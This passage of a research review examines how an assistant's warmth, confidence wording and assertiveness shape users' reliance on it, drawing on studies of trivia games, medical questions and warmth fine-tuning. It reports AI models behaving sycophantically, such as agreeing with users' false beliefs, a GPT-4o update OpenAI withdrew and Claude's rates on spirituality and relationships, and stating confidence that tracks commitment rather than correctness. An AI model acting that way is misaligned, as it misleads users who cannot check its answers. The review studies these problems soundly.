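The effect of a phrase also depends on how the model usually talks. In a second experiment with their trivia game, Zhou and colleagues had 50 people answer the same 30 geography questions with two agents. One agent mixed expressions of certainty with moderate phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's". The other mixed the same moderate phrases with expressions of doubt. Players relied on the moderate phrases 52% of the time when the usually certain agent used them and 57% when the usually doubtful one did, probably because "pretty sure" sounded like a warning from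 an agent that was normally certain.

Players still thought the usually certain agent was more competent (3.35 against 2.45 on a five-point scale), and 74% were willing to work with it again, compared with 40% for the doubtful one. So people can think an agent is more competent and still rely less on a particular answer it gives. Sounding certain most of the time made the agent's moderate answers slightly less persuasive, but it increased reliance overall. The published rates imply that, across all 30 questions, players relied on the certain agent about 67% of the time and on the doubtful one about 41%.

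*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) showed people whole answers with links to sources, whereas the trivia game showed only the opening words. In the study, 404 Americans answered eight difficult yes/no medical questions, using any resources they liked. One group also received plain answers from an AI search engine. Two other groups received the same answers, but half of them opened with doubt, phrased in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and impersonally for the other ("It's unclear, but it seems…"). A fourth group had no AI.

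People gave the same answer as the AI 81% of the time when it never expressed doubt and 75% when it sometimes expressed doubt in the first person. When the doubt was impersonal, the figure was 78%, which was not a statistically significant drop. Doubt seems to have reduced agreement partly by prompting people to check the answers. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of the doubtful answers and 23% of the others.

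When the system expressed doubt in the first person, people's view of its trustworthiness did not change, but their intention to use it fell from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. A developer who wants users to return therefore has a reason to avoid the wording that made people most careful.

The Kim experiment used answers collected in July 2023, and the trivia games used phrases from models of about the same age. Newer work mostly extends these results. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had bilingual people play the trivia game in English and another language. The same people were more likely to ignore expressions of doubt in Japanese than in English. Hedging is more common in Japanese, so "I think" is probably a weaker warning there. As in the game with two agents, people seem to judge an expression of confidence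 against what they normally hear.

### What a model's confidence measures

Deferring more to a model when it sounds sure makes sense if it sounds surest when it is right. Rathi and colleagues tested this by having three models answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages and include an expression of certainty with each answer. When GPT-4o used its strongest expressions, its answers were wrong 15% of the time across languages, from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. It got 19% of all the English questions wrong, so a strong expression in English was a somewhat useful sign that an answer was right.

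Two Llama models were about equally accurate whether they sounded sure or unsure. When they sounded most certain, the larger model was wrong 39% of the time and the smaller one 49%. A user who accepted their confident answers and ignored their doubtful ones would have discarded many correct answers without avoiding many errors.

The models rarely express confidence on their own, so Rathi and colleagues had to prompt them to. But an assistant can seem sure without saying that it is. People rely even more on plain statements, such as "The answer is Tarawa", than on statements that stress certainty, so ordinary answers are no safer.

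Asking a model how sure it is may not help much either. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, June 2026) reports tests of what such ratings measure. A model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later, it saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The model did not know beforehand that it would face this choice.

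Kumaran scored how well the ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, ratings in words scored 0.53 to 0.65. The probability that the model internally assigned to its chosen answer did better, at 0.62 to 0.80. The ratings were better at predicting whether the model would keep its answer than whether the answer was right, typically by 0.13 for ratings in words and 0.20 for numerical ones.

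The ratings might predict a model's decisions well simply because the model commits to any answer with a high enough rating. To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that the internal probabilities could explain. What remained still predicted the model's decisions but was almost unrelated to whether the model was right. Four reasoning models showed the same general pattern. A high rating is therefore partly a sign that the model will commit to an answer, and users may easily mistake it for evidence that the answer is correct.

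*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, June 2026) found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. The researchers showed six open-weight models a question with a possible answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The same answer appeared either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers measured it.

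The researchers trace most of the models' miscalibration to the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. With that training and the usual chat format, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from about 6 percentage points to 22, although accuracy improved from 68% to 73%. So training that makes a model more useful can also make its confidence a worse guide to its accuracy. These were fairly small models from 2024 and 2025, and the effects varied a lot between them. In the larger Llama model, for instance, treating the answer as its own raised confidence by only 1.5 points on one measure.

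Both papers measured confidence ratings and probabilities rather than the tone of ordinary answers, so their findings may not apply to tone. The findings still give users reason to doubt that a model's confidence has the same basis as a careful expert's.

An assistant's refusal to change an answer is likewise evidence that the answer is right only if the assistant backs down more often when it is wrong. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time, and users object to its answers at random. If it holds firm on 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, an answer it refuses to change has an 81% chance of being right, barely higher than before the objection. If it holds firm on only 40% of its wrong answers, the chance rises to 90%.

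Little is known about whether users notice the difference. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites evidence that people are more sensitive to whether a model's responses are consistent than to whether they are correct. An assistant that never changes its answer might therefore seem more reliable than one that corrects its mistakes. But that evidence is about inconsistency in general rather than how an assistant responds to an objection.

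### When assertiveness backfires

Telling people what to do can make them less willing to do it. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) asked 158 Americans to imagine planning something they knew they shouldn't do, such as eating fast food despite high blood pressure. A chatbot then recommended the better option, either directly (e.g. "You should not buy a new larger television. You should save your money instead.") or as a polite suggestion (e.g. "have you considered trying a lighter meal").

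The table shows average ratings on seven-point scales, and how many of the participants' written responses expressed an intention to change.

| Outcome | Direct | Polite |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 |
| Feeling that the message threatened their freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 |
| Persuasiveness of the message | 2.62 | 3.44 |
| Responses expressing an intention to change | 10.8% | 32.7% |

One participant who received direct feedback wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct". This reactance shows that people can reject advice without doubting the advisor's competence. Many participants who received polite feedback thought the chatbot was trying to help them, which suggests that people sometimes infer good intent from a considerate tone.

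The result is also evidence that an assistant's manner matters, because every version recommended the same kind of change. But the messages also differed in content. Some of the polite ones gave a reason, for example that a meal with vegetables would be healthier, while the direct ones only gave instructions. Participants also had nothing at stake and only said what they would do. The researchers analysed each person's two responses as if they came from different people, although the gap in intentions is large enough to remain after correcting for this.

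Directness doesn't always backfire. Cox and colleagues cite work by Metzger and colleagues in which people trusted chatbots more when they communicated with high authority. They also cite a study by Carpenter and Pascual in which people complied more with a direct request followed by a reminder that they were free to refuse than with a direct request alone or a polite one. This suggests that people object to pressure rather than clarity. If so, an assistant could state firmly that antibiotics don't work against colds without provoking much resistance, as long as it didn't order people to throw their pills away.

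Claims of competence can also backfire by raising expectations. In the first experiment of *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, 140 people planned a trip with what they thought was an AI agent, but trained human operators wrote the replies. Some participants first read that the agent was modelled on a "trained professional travel assistant" or a "shrewd travel executive", and others that it was modelled on a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager". The operators didn't know which description each participant had seen.

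People who read one of the competent descriptions expected the agent to be easier to use than people who read a less competent one (3.10 against 2.41 on a five-point scale). After using it, they rated it as harder to use than the other group did (3.58 against 4.02). They were also less willing to keep using it (3.42 against 4.25). The researchers conclude that people judge an agent by the difference between what they expected and what they got.

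Usability ratings also rose for the agent described as an expert, but it exceeded expectations by less than the one described as a toddler. The operators were also good at the task, and a real agent that performed as badly as a toddler would gain little from an honest description. The experiment measured willingness to use the agent, not deference to its advice, and in the same paper, describing an agent as competent attracted new users. A developer may therefore gain users by exaggerating a system's competence and then lose some of them once they have tried it.

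### When deference is undue

A confident manner is most likely to cause undue deference when people can't judge the answer themselves, don't find out whether it was right, and hear an assistant that sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong. Many medical and legal questions meet the first two conditions. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests that people may accept a model's output without checking it when a task demands more time or thought than they can spare. It also cites evidence that people struggle to predict how well a model will do in one field from its performance in another.

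People's assumptions about computers may also lead them to defer too much to assertive assistants. In a third experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on strong expressions of certainty 90% of the time for mathematics questions and 83% for law questions, although they had no evidence that the agent was better at mathematics.

People who rely heavily on a confident assistant aren't necessarily deferring too much, because following an assistant that is usually right can be the best policy even if some of its answers are wrong. To tell whether they are, researchers need to measure separately how often people follow right answers and wrong ones. Kim and colleagues' exploratory analysis comes close to this. Each question had only two possible answers, so the accuracy figures also show how often people gave the same answer as the AI.

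| Group | Gave the AI's answer when it was right | Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI that never expressed doubt | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| AI with first-person doubt on half its answers | 90.2% | 52.2% |
| AI with impersonal doubt on half its answers | 88.7% | 59.9% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% |

The last row shows how often people reached the AI's answer without seeing it. Compared with people who didn't see the AI's answers, those who saw plain answers were 10.6 percentage points more likely to be right when the AI was right, and 31.7 points more likely to be wrong when the AI was wrong. If those figures stayed the same, the AI would have to be right on more than about 75% of questions (31.7 / (31.7 + 10.6)) for people to do better with it than without it, but it was right on only half. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, the threshold falls to about 58%.

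First-person doubt made people more discerning. They followed wrong answers less often, by about 15 points, but followed right ones as often as before. This happened even though the researchers assigned doubt at random, so the doubtful answers were no more likely to be wrong. The benefit probably came from extra checking, which people could do because they had a web browser and plenty of time. Impersonal doubt did clearer harm. When the AI was right, people in that group answered correctly 95% of the time if it expressed no doubt, but only 83% of the time if it did.

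A better test would record people's answers before they see the advice and compare three versions of the same assistant: one that always sounds sure, one that expresses doubt at random, and one that expresses doubt mainly when it is likely to be wrong. If people follow confidence whatever its basis, the always-sure version should increase switching to wrong answers about as much as switching to right ones. Whether this harms them depends on the assistant's accuracy. When the assistant contradicts the user on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right. If a sure tone makes people switch in ten more of every hundred such cases, they gain four right answers on balance when the assistant is right in seven of those ten, and lose four when it is right in only three.

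In longer tasks, such as writing a report, people may have no single answer to switch to, so deference may need to be measured differently. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) planted plausible errors in a model's responses and measured how much those errors influenced the work people submitted. Researchers could test assertiveness the same way, by varying how sure the model sounds and counting how many of its correct claims and how many of the planted errors people keep.

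## What the findings imply for the design of a model's character

Developers shape an assistant's character, or persona, by training the model further and by writing instructions for it to follow in every conversation. In most of the experiments on users, a warm tone affected ratings more than decisions, but researchers usually kept the advice the same while they varied the tone. Making a real model friendlier may also change its advice, so these results don't show that developers are free to pick whatever tone people enjoy.

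### Whether a warmer model stays as accurate

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to sound warmer and counted their mistakes. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing their meaning or facts. They fine-tuned each model on the rewritten replies, training it a little further to imitate them. Human raters confirmed that the models' new replies seemed warmer.

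The original and warm versions of five models answered the same questions from four tests, on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Warmth training raised error rates in all five models, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was largest in medicine (8.6 points) and smallest in trivia (4.9). The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which overstates the typical increase on a plain question.

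The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. In some versions the user mentioned a feeling, admired the model or said how much was at stake. In others the user suggested a wrong answer, for example by asking for the capital of France and guessing London. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the original models.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models |
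|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 points |
| Question and a remark about the stakes | 7.4 points |
| Question and an emotion of any kind | 8.9 points |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 points |
| Question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 points |
| Question and a wrong belief | 11.0 points |
| Question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

Warmth training did the most damage when users were sad or already mistaken. These users may also be unlikely to catch the model's errors, since someone who is upset may not feel like checking and someone who is mistaken will find the wrong answer plausible.

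Sycophancy explains only part of the loss. The warm models made more errors even when the user had expressed no belief for them to agree with, and a medical exam question gives little hint of what the user wants to hear. A general loss of capability doesn't explain the errors either, because the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. A developer who ran only these tests would probably conclude that the warm model was as good as the original.

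Ibrahim and colleagues checked two other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter replies, and shorter replies contained more errors, but adjusting for length reduced the average loss of accuracy only from 7.4 points to 7.0. To test whether fine-tuning of any kind might do some harm, the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13. The comparison is slightly uneven for GPT-4o, whose cold version needed a lower learning rate, but the other two models had identical settings for warm and cold training.

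It is less clear which part of warmth caused the errors. The rewritten replies contained more empathy, informal language and validation of what the user had said. Validation is close to agreement, so the training may have changed the models' stance as well as their tone. The researchers told GPT-4o to preserve the facts in its rewrites, but they compared only a random sample of 50 with the originals. Repeating the training with greetings and sympathy but no validation could show whether friendly wording does any harm by itself.

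Instructing a model to be warmer can also make it less accurate, without any further training. When the researchers told three of the models to be warmer, accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than after fine-tuning. But when the user had expressed a wrong belief, it still fell by as much as 14 points in one model and 12 in another.

All five models date from 2024, and today's models are much more capable, so the size of the loss may well have changed. Large developers also use more elaborate training than Ibrahim and colleagues did, which could reduce the problem. But the researchers trained on ordinary conversations, and a company building a companion app might use far more emotional ones. Small companies often customise models with the kind of fine-tuning the researchers used, so the result may apply more directly to them than to the leading developers.

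The experiment shows that warmth and accuracy can conflict by default, but not that the conflict is unavoidable. It may arise because people often soften the truth to be kind, and a model that learns from human conversations learns the two habits together. The people who rate replies during training may also reward kindness over correctness. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. They say it is an open question whether either method would preserve both qualities.

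If adding warmth does reduce accuracy, people have reason to give a friendly assistant's advice slightly less weight than advice from an otherwise similar assistant with a neutral tone. They seem to do the opposite, since greetings made an agent in the trivia game seem a little more competent.

### How much harm comes from the advice and how much from the tone

Warmth can mislead people by making an assistant's answers worse or by making people more willing to accept them. A rough calculation helps compare the two effects. Suppose that 20% of an assistant's answers are wrong and that users follow 60% of the wrong ones. Then 12 of every 100 answers mislead someone (20 × 0.60). Warmth training might raise the error rate by 7.43 percentage points, as it did in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, and friendly wording might raise reliance by 1.7 points, as the greetings did in the trivia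 game.

| Assistant | Answers that are wrong | Wrong answers that users follow | Misleading answers per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 20% | 60% | 12.0 |
| Friendlier wording, same accuracy | 20% | 61.7% | 12.3 |
| More errors, same wording | 27.43% | 60% | 16.5 |
| Friendlier wording and more errors | 27.43% | 61.7% | 16.9 |

Going by these borrowed figures, warmth does harm mainly by making the advice less accurate. The additional errors mislead people in 4.5 more cases per 100, while the friendlier wording alone misleads them in only 0.3 more. The wording would do as much harm as the additional errors only if it raised the share of wrong answers that users follow from 60% to about 82%.

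*The Decision to Verify* gives a less reassuring estimate of the wording's effect. In that experiment, a warm tone roughly doubled the odds that people chose the chatbot's answer when it was wrong. For the same assistant, that odds ratio of 2.05 would raise the share of wrong answers that users follow from 60% to 75%, and the number of answers that mislead users from 12 to 15.1 per 100. The result was statistically fragile, but if it is right, the wording does about two-thirds as much harm as the errors.

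The calculation can only illustrate the argument, because its figures come from different models, tasks and people, and the starting values of 20% and 60% are invented. Players in the trivia game saw an agent's opening words but not its answer, so greetings could have a larger or smaller effect on someone reading a full reply. Nobody in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues had to decide whether to follow the models' answers.

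The calculation also treats all wrong answers alike. A warm model's additional errors are more common when users are already mistaken, and those users will probably accept more than 60% of them. The assistant is then confirming an error instead of causing it. Someone who already planned to take leftover antibiotics may take them whether the assistant approves or says nothing, so the harm is that the assistant failed to stop them. To measure both effects, researchers would have to record people's decisions before and after they consult the original and warm versions of the same model.

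### What developers have chosen

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described the default conversational style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". The same version addressed sycophancy, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode* quotes OpenAI's aim that its models should be like "a firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise".

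About ten weeks later, on 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that did the reverse. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a post of 2 May (archived by Longterm Wiki), OpenAI wrote that the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI had already withdrawn it by then, and its remedies included new training objectives and more tests for sycophancy. The programmer Simon Willison, who had found OpenAI's first explanation thin, praised this one for describing in detail how the company creates and tests its updates. The episode shows that a developer can publish a sensible aim and still train a model that behaves otherwise, so such documents are better evidence of a developer's intentions than of how its models behave.

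OpenAI revised the Model Spec again in October 2026, organising it around five values that include honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI has dropped most of its detailed guidance on style and wants style to adapt to what people prefer. Objectivity remains the default. Users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one based only on a guess about what they want to hear. OpenAI thus lets users change the model's tone easily but its stance only on request, which fits the evidence that a model's agreement with users affects their judgement more than its friendliness does.

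In the revised document, honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI rejects both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what a person really wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, for example, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has made. This approach is consistent with the experiments on assertiveness, in which people resented orders more than suggestions.

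The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI has also removed references to kindness and to loving humanity, which he argues were never matters of style. His objection depends on the difference between a warm tone and good intent. A developer can reasonably let users turn off emojis, but the model should act in their interest whatever style they choose. OpenAI has kept something close to good intent under "care", which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. How much the deletions matter depends on how the models behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

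Anthropic has put more emphasis on character. Ibrahim and colleagues cite its 2024 article *Claude's character* for the aim that its model, Claude, should have a "warm relationship" with users. Mowshowitz contrasts the principles and rules of action in OpenAI's document with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which stresses character and virtue. Developers presumably train character in the hope that a model that cares about people will also tell them the truth in situations that no rule covers. The results on warmth training suggest that a model can instead generalise from kind wording to saying what people want to hear.

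In a passage from *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* that Willison quoted in May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude behaved sycophantically in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and called these two subjects exceptions. Users can rarely check an answer on either subject, and they have more at stake than being right. The figures don't show that Claude's warmth caused the sycophancy, or that users gave its advice more weight as a result. Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* warns that people who talk to an assistant for a long time can enter a feedback loop in which it keeps confirming their views in a way that feels authoritative.

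Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, reports that Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its in-house models on 14 September 2026. The 37-page draft starts from a different concern, which is keeping humans in meaningful control of highly capable AI (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Microsoft intends it to guide development from 2027. Such control depends partly on how much people defer to the AI. A manager who approves every recommendation from an AI assistant without reading it has the authority to overrule the assistant but is not exercising judgement.

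### A warm tone with a steady stance

Cold training did little harm to accuracy and sometimes improved it, so developers could make their assistants cold, but people may ignore a cold assistant when it is right. In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, a chatbot's polite suggestions persuaded people more than its blunt instructions did. However, politeness is not the same as warmth, and blunt instructions are colder than the neutral tone most developers would choose. In the flood-barrier experiment, the neutral assistant was at least as persuasive as the warm one.

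We can use the assistant from the earlier calculation to estimate how much more often users would have to follow a warm assistant to offset its extra errors. Each right answer that a user follows counts as a gain of one, each wrong answer followed as a loss of one, and each ignored answer as zero. If users follow 60% of all answers, a neutral assistant that is right 80% of the time produces a net gain of 0.60 × (80 − 20) = 36 per 100 answers. A warm assistant with an error rate 7.43 percentage points higher would need users to follow about 80% of its answers to match that, because 0.80 × (72.57 − 27.43) ≈ 36. No experiment on tone has found an increase that large across right and wrong answers alike. If a developer could add warmth without losing accuracy, even a small increase in how often users follow answers would be a net benefit.

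The other objection to a cold assistant is that warmth is valuable in itself. People like warm assistants more and feel closer to them, and someone who is ill or grieving may appreciate sympathy even if it doesn't change what they do. A developer who measured only the accuracy of people's decisions would miss these benefits.

Developers could instead keep the warmth and train the model not to change its position to please users. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, agreement swayed people's judgement but a warm tone made no clear difference. If someone felt terrible with a cold and wanted to take leftover antibiotics, an assistant trained this way would express sympathy, say plainly that antibiotics don't work on colds, and suggest what might relieve the symptoms. Users would probably accept this, since praise made Sun and Wang's assistant seem less authentic only when the assistant also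 moved towards the user's opinion.

The best objection is that developers may not be able to train warmth and accuracy separately. Ibrahim and colleagues tried to make models warmer without changing the facts, but the models still made more errors. Until someone shows that training on warm disagreement solves this, developers should assume that a friendlier version is less accurate and test for this. The tests should include users who are sad and users who suggest a wrong answer, because plain questions alone would have missed much of the loss in accuracy.

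A steady assistant can also become stubborn. If it never changes its answer, it will be wrong for longer when the user has a good reason to object, such as a symptom they had forgotten to mention. The assistant should change its mind in response to evidence but not displeasure. Developers can test for this by having simulated users object to both right and wrong answers, sometimes with a good reason and sometimes with only annoyance. A model that changes its answer equally often in all four cases is responding to pressure.

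### Confidence matched to accuracy

People rely heavily on how sure an assistant sounds, so an assistant that sounded sure only when it was likely to be right would help them decide which answers to follow. The case for this is stronger than for any particular level of friendliness, because wording about confidence strongly affected reliance in several experiments. In Kim and colleagues' study of medical questions, expressing doubt in the first person also made people more discerning.

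When users can't check answers themselves, it matters a great deal which answers the assistant expresses doubt about. Suppose an assistant gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones and expresses doubt about 20 of the 100. Users follow 60% of the confident answers and 30% of the doubtful ones, whether the answers are right or wrong. The table compares doubt expressed at random with doubt expressed about 12 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones.

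| Where the doubt falls | Wrong answers that users no longer follow | Right answers that users no longer follow |
|---|---|---|
| At random (4 wrong, 16 right) | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Mostly on errors (12 wrong, 8 right) | 3.6 | 2.4 |

Random doubt leads users to reject four right answers for every wrong one, while well-placed doubt leads them to reject more wrong answers than right ones. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study did better than the users in this example, probably because they had time to look things up. Developers can't count on people to do that when they use an assistant in a hurry.

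Developers may find it hard to make a model express doubt in the right places, because models are often overconfident and their stated confidence is a weak guide to accuracy. They could instead base the wording of an answer on the probability the model assigns to it internally, which was a better guide in Kumaran's tests. They could also use the model's record on similar questions. An assistant that often gets drug doses wrong should express doubt about doses even when a particular answer seems certain.

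A company that makes its assistant honest about uncertainty may also lose users to one whose assistant always sounds sure. In both Kim and colleagues' study and the trivia game, people were less willing to keep using an assistant that expressed doubt. Users who switched for that reason would be worse off than if the first company had hedged less. Fewer might leave if they could see how often each assistant was right, because feedback weakened the appeal of confident advisors in Sah and colleagues' experiments.

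An assistant can express doubt about one part of an answer and be firm about the rest. In the cold example, it can state firmly that antibiotics don't kill viruses but express doubt about whether the illness is a cold. That doubt gives the person a reason to see a doctor if the symptoms get worse, which a vague remark about consulting a professional would not.

### Refusals that explain and offer help

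When an assistant has to refuse, it can give a short reason and offer something useful. For instance, if someone asks for help altering a prescription, it could decline, say that pharmacists rely on the prescription to prevent dangerous combinations, and explain how to get an urgent appointment. Participants in a study by Zheng and colleagues rated refusals with a reason as more helpful and more ethical than refusals without one.

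A friendlier assistant isn't necessarily more willing to help with harmful requests. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained refused such requests about as often as the originals did, but they agreed with more false beliefs. A developer therefore needs separate tests to establish whether a friendlier model will refuse to help forge a prescription and whether it will contradict a user who is wrong about antibiotics.

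The best objection to explaining is that it can do harm. A person who wants to misuse the assistant learns what to leave out of the next request, and an innocent person may feel accused, especially if the reason is ethical. An assistant can reduce both problems by describing the risk in general terms instead of guessing at the user's motive, and by keeping the explanation short when the details would help someone planning harm.

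People rated partial answers higher than any open refusal, but the chatbot in that experiment didn't admit that it had left anything out. An assistant could give the same partial answer and say that it has omitted some details. Users might like that less, and researchers have yet to test whether it would increase users' trust in the assistant's other answers.

Researchers have not shown that explaining a refusal makes people give more weight to later advice. Developers still have good reason to make a model explain its refusals, because an explanation helps people with a legitimate purpose ask again more clearly.

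### Letting users choose the tone

People want different things from an assistant. When people tried a sycophantic assistant alongside two alternatives, nearly half preferred one of the alternatives. A tone setting would give each person the manner they like, and letting them choose also respects their judgement about what kind of conversation is good for them. OpenAI's revised Model Spec similarly has style adapt to people's preferences.

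Letting users choose an assistant's tone might make them less likely to defer to it unduly. Greetings and praise can seem like signs that the assistant cares, but a user who has just selected "friendly" from a menu knows that they result from that setting. It is uncertain whether knowing this weakens the effect of a friendly tone, since people were more willing to follow a robo-advisor called Alex although they presumably knew that a company had chosen the name.

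A serious objection to a tone setting is that users choosing between "friendly" and "professional" may not know that one could give more wrong answers, including about medicine. The setting could work by adding an instruction to the model, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that instructions to be warm sometimes reduced accuracy, especially when the user was mistaken. Sad users may also be the most likely to choose the warmest setting, and warmth training reduced accuracy most when users were sad.

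Developers can answer the objection only by measuring each setting separately. If the friendly version makes no more errors than the neutral one, including when users are upset or suggest a wrong answer, the choice is a matter of taste. If it makes more, the developer could correct the model, warn users, or have the assistant draft each answer in a neutral style and then reword it. When rewording, the model can soften a correction until the user misses it, so the developer would have to check the final wording as well as the draft.

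A tone setting should also not change the assistant's stance, because someone who asks for a friendlier assistant has not asked it to agree with them. If they want it to argue for their side, for example to practise for a debate, they can ask for that, and they will then know that its support is not evidence that they are right.
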